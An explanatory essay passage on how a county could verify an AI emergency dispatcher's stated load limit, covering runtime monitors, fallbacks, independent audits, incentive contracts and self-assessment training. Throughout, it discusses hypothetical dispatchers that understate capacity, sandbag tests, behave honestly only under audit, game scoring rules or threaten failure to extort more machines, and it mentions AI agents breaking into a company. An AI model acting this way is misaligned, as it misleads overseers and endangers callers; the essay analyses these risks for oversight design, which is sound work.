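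Perhaps the county could use a second AI as the backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that a backup doesn't need to be verified in advance if checks during operation can replace that verification. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. But a program can work out whether a command leads to a collision because aircraft follow known physics, whereas it can't work out from a transcript alone whether a frightened caller named the right street.

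*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that the guarantee fails if the backup or the switch fails. If the county keeps the AI, the monitor and the backup in the same room, a flood that cuts power to the building will stop all three.

### How long a rising error rate takes to show

Some failures are too rare to judge from a single day. The dispatcher now takes about 1,000 calls a day and mishandles 1 in 5,000, or 0.2 a day on average. If the rate rose to 1 in 1,000, the highest the county accepts, the dispatcher would mishandle an average of one call a day. But even at the current rate, it mishandles a call on about one day a week.

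A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses until they are too large to be chance. Each day the operators take yesterday's sum, add the day's malfunctions and subtract 0.5, which lies between the normal 0.2 and the worrying 1. If the result is negative, they write 0:

new sum = max(0, old sum + malfunctions − 0.5)

They raise an alarm when the sum reaches 3. In this example, the failure rate rises to 1 in 1,000 at the start of day 5:

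| Day | Malfunctions | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.0 (alarm) |

No single day looks alarming, but the chart signals the change on the sixth day after it begins. If malfunctions are independent, the average delay is 6.4 days, and a healthy dispatcher sets off a false alarm about once in 640 days. A simpler rule, which raises an alarm on any day with three malfunctions, would give a false alarm about every 870 days but take 12.5 days to detect the same change. Lowering the CUSUM's threshold from 3 to 2 shortens the delay to 4.4 days but produces a false alarm every four months.

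Monitoring detects larger changes sooner. At 1 malfunction in 400 calls, the average delay is 2.2 days. In the flood, with 70 calls open and 1 in 100 going wrong, the operators would update the sum after every call, subtracting 0.0005 each time. The fourth malfunction would set off the alarm, on average after 400 calls. At 70 calls an hour, that is nearly six hours into a flood lasting about 14 hours. These figures also assume that the operators learn of each malfunction immediately, which they won't if the crews write their logs at the end of a shift.

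A chart reveals a change sooner when it tracks something that happens more often. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend *safety performance indicators*, which track violations of lesser rules that suggest a serious rule is at risk of being broken. For example, a self-driving car might have to keep a metre away from pedestrians, and engineers would count how often it comes closer without hitting anyone. The county could count calls that wait more than a minute for a vehicle. If the usual number is 10 a day, a rise to 20 would typically show on the chart within two or three days. This count helps only if slow assignments and wrong addresses have a common cause, which the county can check in its load tests.

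### Raising the limit in stages

If the dispatcher has passed its load test at 60 open calls, the county might raise the working limit from 40 to 45, and later to 50. It would keep the chart running and lower the limit again after an alarm. Before each increase, the county should find out what happens if the AI stops.

The fallback's own capacity limits how far the county can go. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) make the equivalent point about mobile robots: a Simplex system can give its main controller only as much freedom as its backup's proven range allows.

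If the fallback can carry F open calls in its crude way, and noticing a collapse and handing over takes t hours, new calls keep arriving in the meantime. With calls lasting an hour on average, a dispatcher with L open calls receives about L new ones an hour. If none of the old ones closes during the handover, the fallback inherits L + tL calls, so

L ≤ F / (1 + t)

If the fallback can carry 56 calls and the handover takes ten minutes, the county can allow only 48 open calls. Cutting the handover to two minutes raises the limit to 54. A better monitor cannot raise it above 56, and running at 70 with a ten-minute handover would need a fallback that can carry 82. The county could therefore prove that its AI handles 60 calls well and still have to stop at 48, below the 50 that the AI originally stated.

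Jäger and colleagues give their robots more freedom by keeping several backups and choosing among them to suit the situation. The county could similarly arrange for neighbouring counties to take its overflow, though a flood may hit them on the same night. It also has to test the fallback, for instance by switching the AI off for ten minutes during a quiet spell, because human dispatchers who haven't placed an ambulance for two years will be slower than the plan assumes.

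Raising the limit doesn't by itself produce evidence. If no more than 40 calls are ever open at once, the county learns nothing about whether the system can handle 55, even with a working limit of 55. To increase the load, the county could take over a neighbour's calls for a weekend while the neighbour's own dispatchers sit ready to take them back. That would be a real test with a fallback, although callers would bear some risk and the tested bound should already be above 55.

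Bloomfield and Rushby describe how aviation treats failures during this kind of gradual extension. Airlines report every incident, investigators look for the cause, and the authorities order a correction or, in extreme cases, ground the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which correcting faults this way makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if it keeps flying and some repairs are imperfect. Repairs to a language model are harder to confine to the fault, because a new prompt or new training can change its behaviour elsewhere.

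### Sudden collapse and shared errors

A CUSUM chart detects a change only after it has happened, so it can't warn that a dispatcher that works normally at 65 calls an hour will start sending crews to the wrong addresses at 66. For this kind of failure, the guard and the fallback are far more useful than any chart. The harm depends on how quickly somebody notices. At 66 calls an hour, 11 new callers ring in the ten minutes before the first crews reach a wrong address and discover the error. A guard that compares each destination with the position of the caller's phone could stop the first wrong order before the ambulance left.

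Many errors, such as ranking a stroke below a broken wrist, are too subtle for a simple guard to catch. A second language model could read every transcript and flag bad decisions, which human staff couldn't do at this volume. If the dispatcher mishandles 1 call in 1,000 and the monitor misses one error in ten, multiplying the rates gives 1 undetected error in 10,000 calls. That estimate assumes the monitor is as good at catching the dispatcher's errors as it is at catching others.

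That multiplication assumes that the two systems fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to establish this and no strong reason to believe it, because some situations are hard and may cause every system to fail at once. Suppose half of the dispatcher's errors are slips, and the monitor misses 10 per cent of them. The other half come from ambiguous calls that mislead both models, and the monitor misses 90 per cent of those. It then misses half of all the errors, so there is one unnoticed malfunction in every 2,000 calls, five times the rate that the multiplication gives. Operators who had tested the monitor only on obvious mistakes wouldn't discover this higher rate.

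Using a model from a different developer may reduce the overlap, but nobody can say by how much, since developers train their models on much of the same text. The monitor can also perform poorly for reasons unrelated to the overlap. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the outside investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' findings were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

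### Who is independent of whom

A record can be independent of the AI and still belong to someone with an interest in the result:

| Evidence | Who controls it | Independent of |
|---|---|---|
| The dispatcher's status reports | The AI and the company behind it | The county |
| Server logs and processor meters | The company that runs the machines | The AI, if it can't write to them, and the county |
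| Vehicle positions and crew logs | The county | The AI and the company |
| Telephone network's call records | The telephone company | All three |
| Hospital arrival times | The hospital | All three |

The county isn't neutral either, because the officials who bought the dispatcher may prefer to record traffic as the cause of a late ambulance. An outside auditor can correct for this only if they get the telephone and hospital records directly and don't depend on the county or the company for their next contract.

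On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same with "employee-like access". Six days later, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner but conceded that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

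Anthropic is paying for this work itself but wants pooled or government funding in the long run, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they examine. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

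OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. These organisations have much less access than an employee. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, and at most two seem free to talk to staff, a safety researcher told NPR in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

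None of the announced assessments covers load limits. Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. If the county uses one of those models, the findings could help it judge how likely its dispatcher is to fail on purpose, but not how many calls the dispatcher can handle. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are very difficult to generalize beyond the settings of the test.

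The Illinois General Assembly has gone further with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the findings. The developer has to give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the work and publish the report with redactions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that California and New York have similar laws but don't require audits.

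The auditor checks whether a developer has met the act's requirements, which mainly concern catastrophic risk. This is the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with certain weapons, acts without human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or escapes control. If the dispatcher lost track of calls during a flood and 60 people died, the death toll would be high enough, but the act doesn't list that kind of failure. A dispatcher that threatened to fail unless it got more machines might come closer, since extortion is one of the crimes named. The developer must also publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, but that duty doesn't require a load limit.

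The audits also apply only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. They would not cover a smaller company that builds a dispatcher on someone else's model. Congress could still change the rules. A House bill introduced in July would have barred states from imposing new audit duties on developers, but the outline of a revised version, published on 19 November, would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text of the revised bill had not been published by the end of November.

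## Can the rules be set so that an honest statement pays?

The county can use tests and monitoring to try to find out whether the dispatcher's limit of 50 calls is true. It could also try to set rules that leave the dispatcher worse off if it states a false limit. Economists have worked on this problem for decades, because lenders and factory planners also depend on figures from people who know more than they do. Rauba and colleagues argue that the same theory applies to AI agents. In their view, scheming is a rational response to imperfect monitoring for an agent that has its own objective, has private information and knows it is being overseen.

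Suppose for now that the dispatcher responds to rewards and penalties, which we can count in points.

### Audits with penalties

Suppose that stating too low a limit gains the AI g points. Auditors check a share p of its claims, and when they check a false one, they detect it with probability d. The AI then loses the gain and pays a penalty of f points. On average, a false claim is worth

(1 − pd)g − pdf = g − pd(g + f)

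An honest claim is worth 0, so it is a better choice than a false one when pd(g + f) is greater than g. With a gain (g) of 1 and a penalty (f) of 4, pd must exceed 0.2. The county then has to audit more than 20 per cent of claims if audits detect every false claim, and more than 40 per cent if they detect half. If they detect only one in ten, auditing every claim isn't enough.

The county can afford many audits, because a load test on copies takes only days. It is harder to raise d, since a dispatcher that states a false limit can also fail the test on purpose. A larger penalty makes up for poor detection, but it also falls on honest systems that the auditors wrongly accuse. If that happens in a share e of audits, honesty pays only when

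p[d(g + f) − ef] > g

With d at 0.5 and e at 0.2, the county has to audit 59 per cent of claims instead of 40. In the auditing game, even with training, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused two of the three harmless models. Five models are too few to give reliable rates, but if these rates held, no amount of auditing would make honesty the better choice, and a larger penalty would make it even less worthwhile.

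Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered audits that are expensive but never wrong. In his model, one party's income varies, and the other party can learn it only through an audit. Without an audit, the payment between them can't depend on the income, because the informed party would always claim the income that brought the smallest payment. The best contract therefore resembles a loan. For example, if a shop repays a fixed £50,000, the lender doesn't audit it. If the shop says it can't pay that much, the lender audits it and accepts less.

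The county could similarly assume that the dispatcher can carry 70 calls on its present machines, and test it only if it says it can't. But Townsend's contract must also ensure that a shop that really is short of money loses less by calling in the auditors than by paying in full. If an audit brings a high risk of false accusation, a heavy penalty for understating capacity can lead a dispatcher with a true limit of 50 to overstate it by accepting 70 calls without objection.

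Townsend found that random audits can do better than a fixed rule about which claims to audit. However, the county may be tempted to cancel them, because once the threat of an audit has made every claim honest, each audit costs money and finds no false claims. If the county stops auditing, there is again a reason to make false claims. In Townsend's model, the parties agree on the rules in advance and stick to them. The county could write the number of audits into the contract and have an outside auditor choose the dates.

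### Paying for promises

Soviet factory managers had good reason to understate what their factories could produce, because a low target was easier to beat. In 1971 the Soviet Union introduced a bonus that also depended on the target a factory chose for itself. Weitzman's *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) explains why this bonus could make managers tell the truth.

Suppose the county pays the dispatcher 2 points for each call it promises to carry, adds 1 for each call above the promise and subtracts 3 for each call short of it. If the dispatcher can carry 70 calls, it earns the following:

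| Promise | Points for the promise | Adjustment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | +20 | 120 |
| 70 | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| 90 | 180 | −60 | 120 |

Promising one more call earns 2 points. Below 70, this is a net gain of 1 because it forfeits a bonus of 1, but above 70 it is a net loss of 1 because it incurs a penalty of 3, so promising 70 calls gives the highest score. The same reasoning works whenever the points per promised call fall between the bonus and the penalty.

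This scheme has a big advantage over audits, because the county doesn't need to know whether a dispatcher is unable to carry more calls or unwilling to. A dispatcher that promises 50 and deliberately stops at 50 earns only 100 points. One that prefers to save effort will still promise 70 if it values the effort saved on each call at less than 2 points.

The county can also deduct points for extra machines. Suppose it awards points for at most 70 calls and deducts 30 for doubling the dispatcher's capacity. If the extra machines raise the dispatcher's limit from 50 to 70, the dispatcher gains 40 points and should ask for the machines. If it can already carry 70, it would lose 30 points by asking.

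An AI that is unsure of its limit has to choose how much risk to take. Weitzman showed that its best promise is one that it expects to keep with a probability of

(penalty − rate for promised calls) / (penalty − bonus)

With the rates above, this is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half, so the dispatcher would break its promise in half of all floods, and the promise would not be much use. Raising the penalty to 21 makes it 19/20, or 95 per cent. If the dispatcher estimates that its limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 80 calls, it will promise 70 under the lower penalty and 61 under the higher one.

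Weitzman recommends setting the three rates in proportion to the value of promised output, the value of unexpected output and the harm from an unexpected shortfall. This supports a high penalty for shortfalls here, because a shortfall leaves callers waiting, while spare capacity discovered during a flood is worth little if the county has already called in human dispatchers.

The scheme has two practical difficulties. The county can't observe how the dispatcher handles 70 calls on a day when only 40 come in, so it would have to award the points for performance in simulated floods. The scheme also rewards the dispatcher for stating what it believes, so an overconfident dispatcher will still promise too much.

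### The ratchet effect

Weitzman's scheme reduces but doesn't remove the ratchet effect, in which good performance brings a tougher target. Under the Soviet rules, a factory received a fixed bonus for a starting target, and the rate for promised output applied only to the difference between the promise and that target.

Suppose the dispatcher gets 100 points for 50 calls and 2 points for each promised call above 50. If it honestly promises 70, it earns 140 in the first year. The county then makes 70 the new target, so from the second year on the dispatcher earns only 100 points for 70 calls, the same as it would have earned for 50 if it had hidden its extra capacity. If the effort of handling each extra call is worth half a point a year, the extra 20 calls use up 10 points a year and cancel the first-year gain of 40 after four years. A system due to run for longer than that does better to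 hide what it can do.

If the county instead commits to a starting target of 50 for the whole period, honesty earns 40 extra points every year at a cost of 10. The Soviet reform was meant to work this way, with targets and rates fixed for five years. Weitzman thought this made the problem much less severe, but noted that the authorities had sometimes altered earlier schemes.

*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) studies a planner who can't commit to future terms. The planner doesn't know whether a firm is highly productive, and sets new terms after seeing its first year's output. A productive firm earns more if the planner thinks it is probably unproductive, so it has a reason to produce less at first. To get it to reveal its ability, the planner may have to offer a larger first-year bonus than would otherwise be sensible. A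 county that can't promise not to change the load may therefore have to pay more for an honest answer.

The evidence from human workplaces is mixed. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* cites several studies of workers restricting their output. It adds that the problem also arises when a firm installs new equipment and has to learn how much output to expect, which is much like buying a new AI. But *The Ratchet Effect*, based on yearly surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that targets rose after good performance and that managers then considered them easier, so it rejects the ratchet effect in its data. Perhaps raising a target does little harm if good performers keep part of the benefit.

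It isn't clear what a promise to a language model would mean. A factory manager can remember how the planners behaved last year, but the model has information about what the county did only if its training or context window includes it. The model also can't enforce a contract. The promise may also be unnecessary, because the county may have replaced the model by next year, and a model whose goals concern only its own workload has no reason to consider its successor's. The company that sells the dispatcher keeps records and employs lawyers, so a promise not to raise the load for three years would probably influence the company more than the model.

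### Scoring forecasts

The county could ask for a probability instead of a promise. A *proper scoring rule* scores forecasts against what happens, so that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe.

The Brier score is a common example. Suppose the dispatcher forecasts a probability q of getting through a flood with 60 open calls at an acceptable failure rate. Its penalty is (1 − q)² if it succeeds and q² if it fails. If it really believes that the probability is b, it expects an average penalty of

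b(1 − q)² + (1 − b)q² = (q − b)² + b(1 − b)

The forecast affects only the first part, which is smallest when q equals b. A dispatcher that believes it has a 70 per cent chance expects a penalty of 0.21 if it forecasts 70 per cent, and 0.25 if it forecasts either 50 or 90 per cent. Without the squares, the rule would encourage exaggeration, because the expected penalty would be 0.42 for an honest forecast of 70 per cent but only 0.30 for a forecast of 100 per cent.

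A proper scoring rule can fail if the forecast determines whether anyone attempts the task. Suppose the county gives the dispatcher 60 calls only if it forecasts at least a 90 per cent chance of success. A dispatcher that believes its chance is 95 per cent expects a penalty of 0.0475 for saying so. If it says 50 per cent, the county doesn't give it the calls, so its forecast is never scored and it gets no penalty.

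The county could charge for turning work down, but the size of the charge matters:

| What the AI believes | Lowest expected penalty if it gets the work | Declining costs 0 | Declining costs 0.09 | Declining costs 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance | 0.0475 | Declines | Accepts | Accepts |
| 85% chance | 0.13 | Declines | Declines | Accepts |
| 70% chance | 0.25 | Declines | Declines | Declines |

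A penalty of 0.09 for declining works because it equals the expected penalty for an honest forecast of exactly 90 per cent. It doesn't make forecasts below 90 per cent informative, because the AI receives the same penalty whether it says 20 or 85. A small gain from declining can also upset the balance. If the AI gains 0.05 by saving effort, its net penalty for declining is only 0.04, so it will decline even if it believes its chance of success is 95 per cent.

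A simpler remedy is for the county to run a copy of the dispatcher through a simulated flood whatever the dispatcher forecasts, so that every forecast gets a score.

The dispatcher could still get a perfect score by forecasting no chance of success and then failing on purpose, so the county has to reward success as well as accuracy. If the dispatcher believes its chance of success is 70 per cent, a reward of more than 0.3 for each success is enough to make trying worthwhile. The reward doesn't change the best forecast, because it doesn't depend on what the dispatcher said.

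### Sharing machines without payments

Suppose the county also has AI systems for fire engines and flood warnings, and all three share a fixed number of processors. In *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*, Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani (2026) studied how to share a limited supply when only the recipients know their needs and the planner can't use payments. They mention GetUsPPE, a charity that relied on health facilities' own statements of need and received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment within three weeks during the Covid-19 pandemic.

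One rule under which recipients gain nothing by lying is a cap, which gives each recipient what it asks for up to a fixed maximum. With a cap of 30 processors, a system that needs 20 gets 20, and one that needs 50 gets 30 however much it exaggerates. Salamat and colleagues prove that in a two-stage problem, a cap is the best rule of this kind when a surplus does its recipient little enough harm. If a surplus is very harmful, the planner can sometimes do better by offering only certain amounts.

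In another simulation, a planner wrongly assumed that three recipients would be truthful. The average loss was largest, at about 36 per cent, when supplies were 40 per cent of expected need. It was smaller when supplies were very scarce, because exaggerating gained recipients little, and when supplies were plentiful, because nobody needed to exaggerate. Rules designed for strategic recipients recovered part of the loss.

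The main obstacle for the county is that any surplus in the model leaves its recipient worse off, whereas an AI that can always use another processor will ask for the maximum allowed. The county could subtract points for idle processors, but the AI might then keep them busy with pointless work.

*Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) assumes that applicants can exaggerate their claims but that larger exaggerations are harder to make. If places always go to the highest claims, applicants near the cut-off have a strong reason to exaggerate. The best rule may instead allocate some places partly by lottery among applicants in the middle, which makes exaggeration less worthwhile and loses little because those applicants are about equally deserving. A county would struggle to defend a lottery between its fire and ambulance services. The dispatcher's requests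 are also cheap talk, meaning that exaggerating them takes no effort, so the county would first need to ask for evidence that is hard to fake.

### What is a reward for an AI?

The company that sells the dispatcher is the easiest party to reward, since it wants money. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) examines contracts for a supplier who secretly chooses which language model to use and how many tokens to spend. Paying by the token encourages the supplier to waste tokens or quietly use a cheaper model, so the paper proposes giving the supplier a share of the result's value. In the simplest version, if the supplier needs a share of at least 4 per cent to make running a model worthwhile, the customer does best by offering the square root of 0.04, or 20 per cent.

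That could improve the company's choice of model and instructions, but it doesn't show that the model itself responds to money. In Sreenivas and Larson's simulations, a simple learning algorithm that chose between models learned to respond to money.

A reward can mean at least two things for a language model. During training, it is the score that makes some outputs more common than others. In a prompt, it is only a description of a reward, and its effect depends on how training shaped the model's response to such text. For example, Kimi K2.6 often expressed doubt about a note describing the consequences of scoring well, then answered honestly.

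*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats responses to incentives as features of an agent's behaviour, without claiming that the agent experiences anything. Its experiment covered two models and 60 tasks, with no real payments, and it didn't model how an agent might adapt to the checks themselves. The county can't assume that a penalty of 4 points will have the effect the formula predicts. It would have to vary the stated penalty and see whether the dispatcher's claims change.

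### Training a model to assess itself

The most direct approach is to reward accurate self-assessment in training. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) did this with six small open models. Before answering a question, each model had to choose whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system.

The researchers had each model attempt every question five times. They labelled a mathematics question solvable if at least one answer was right, and a multiple-choice science question solvable if at least three were. They then used reinforcement learning, giving the model +1 when its choice matched the label and −1 when it didn't.

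They measured the results with macro F1, which averages how well the model identifies the questions it can solve and the ones it can't. A perfect score is 1. The score of one model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 0.51 to 0.80 on mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 on science. The models' ability to solve problems stayed about the same on average.

When the researchers used a simpler method, training the models to copy the correct labels directly, the models kept on average only 34 per cent of their performance in mathematics and 20 per cent in science. Training a dispatcher to state its limit could therefore reduce how much load it can safely carry.

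To check whether the models had learned only which questions are generally hard, Yang and colleagues compared two of them with an unrelated model on 722 programming problems. Each trained model's choices followed its own success rates more closely than the unrelated model's. The trained models also beat a rule that delegated the problems the unrelated model found hardest. Their training had used only mathematics or science, so some of what they learned carried over to a new kind of work. However, the correlations between their choices and their own success were modest, at 0.22 to 0.32 after allowing for the unrelated model's results.

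When the trained Qwen3-4B chose which mathematics questions to pass to a much larger model, the two together got 80 per cent right, compared with 72 per cent when the same number were passed on at random.

These experiments involved single questions rather than many calls at once. The models' only gain from delegating was the reward for a correct choice, whereas the dispatcher might gain machines or less work.

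### Honesty, or a match with the check?

This training rewards a model for matching a label, and the label may not mean what users think. A model that gets a mathematics question right in only 13 per cent of attempts has about an even chance of at least one success in five. If it succeeds once, it can earn full marks for claiming that it can solve a question it usually gets wrong. The county wants 999 calls in 1,000 to go right at the first attempt, so a dispatcher trained on a label like this could overstate its limit without having learned to deceive.

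The labels are also reliable only if the model did its best when the researchers measured its ability. If it had failed on purpose at 60 calls, training would reward it for saying it can't carry 60, just as the scoring rule rewards a correct forecast of deliberate failure.

Training on audit results creates a similar risk. The dispatcher might learn to state its limit accurately everywhere, or only in situations that look like an audit, and it would score equally well on the training audits either way. The transfer to programming is some evidence that it would learn to be accurate everywhere, but those models had nothing to gain from a false answer.

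The county should therefore keep some audits out of training and vary what each copy stands to gain in them, to test whether a motive affects its statement. If all the copies state that they can carry 70 calls, and then do so in simulated floods unlike those in training, the county has better reason to believe the next statement.
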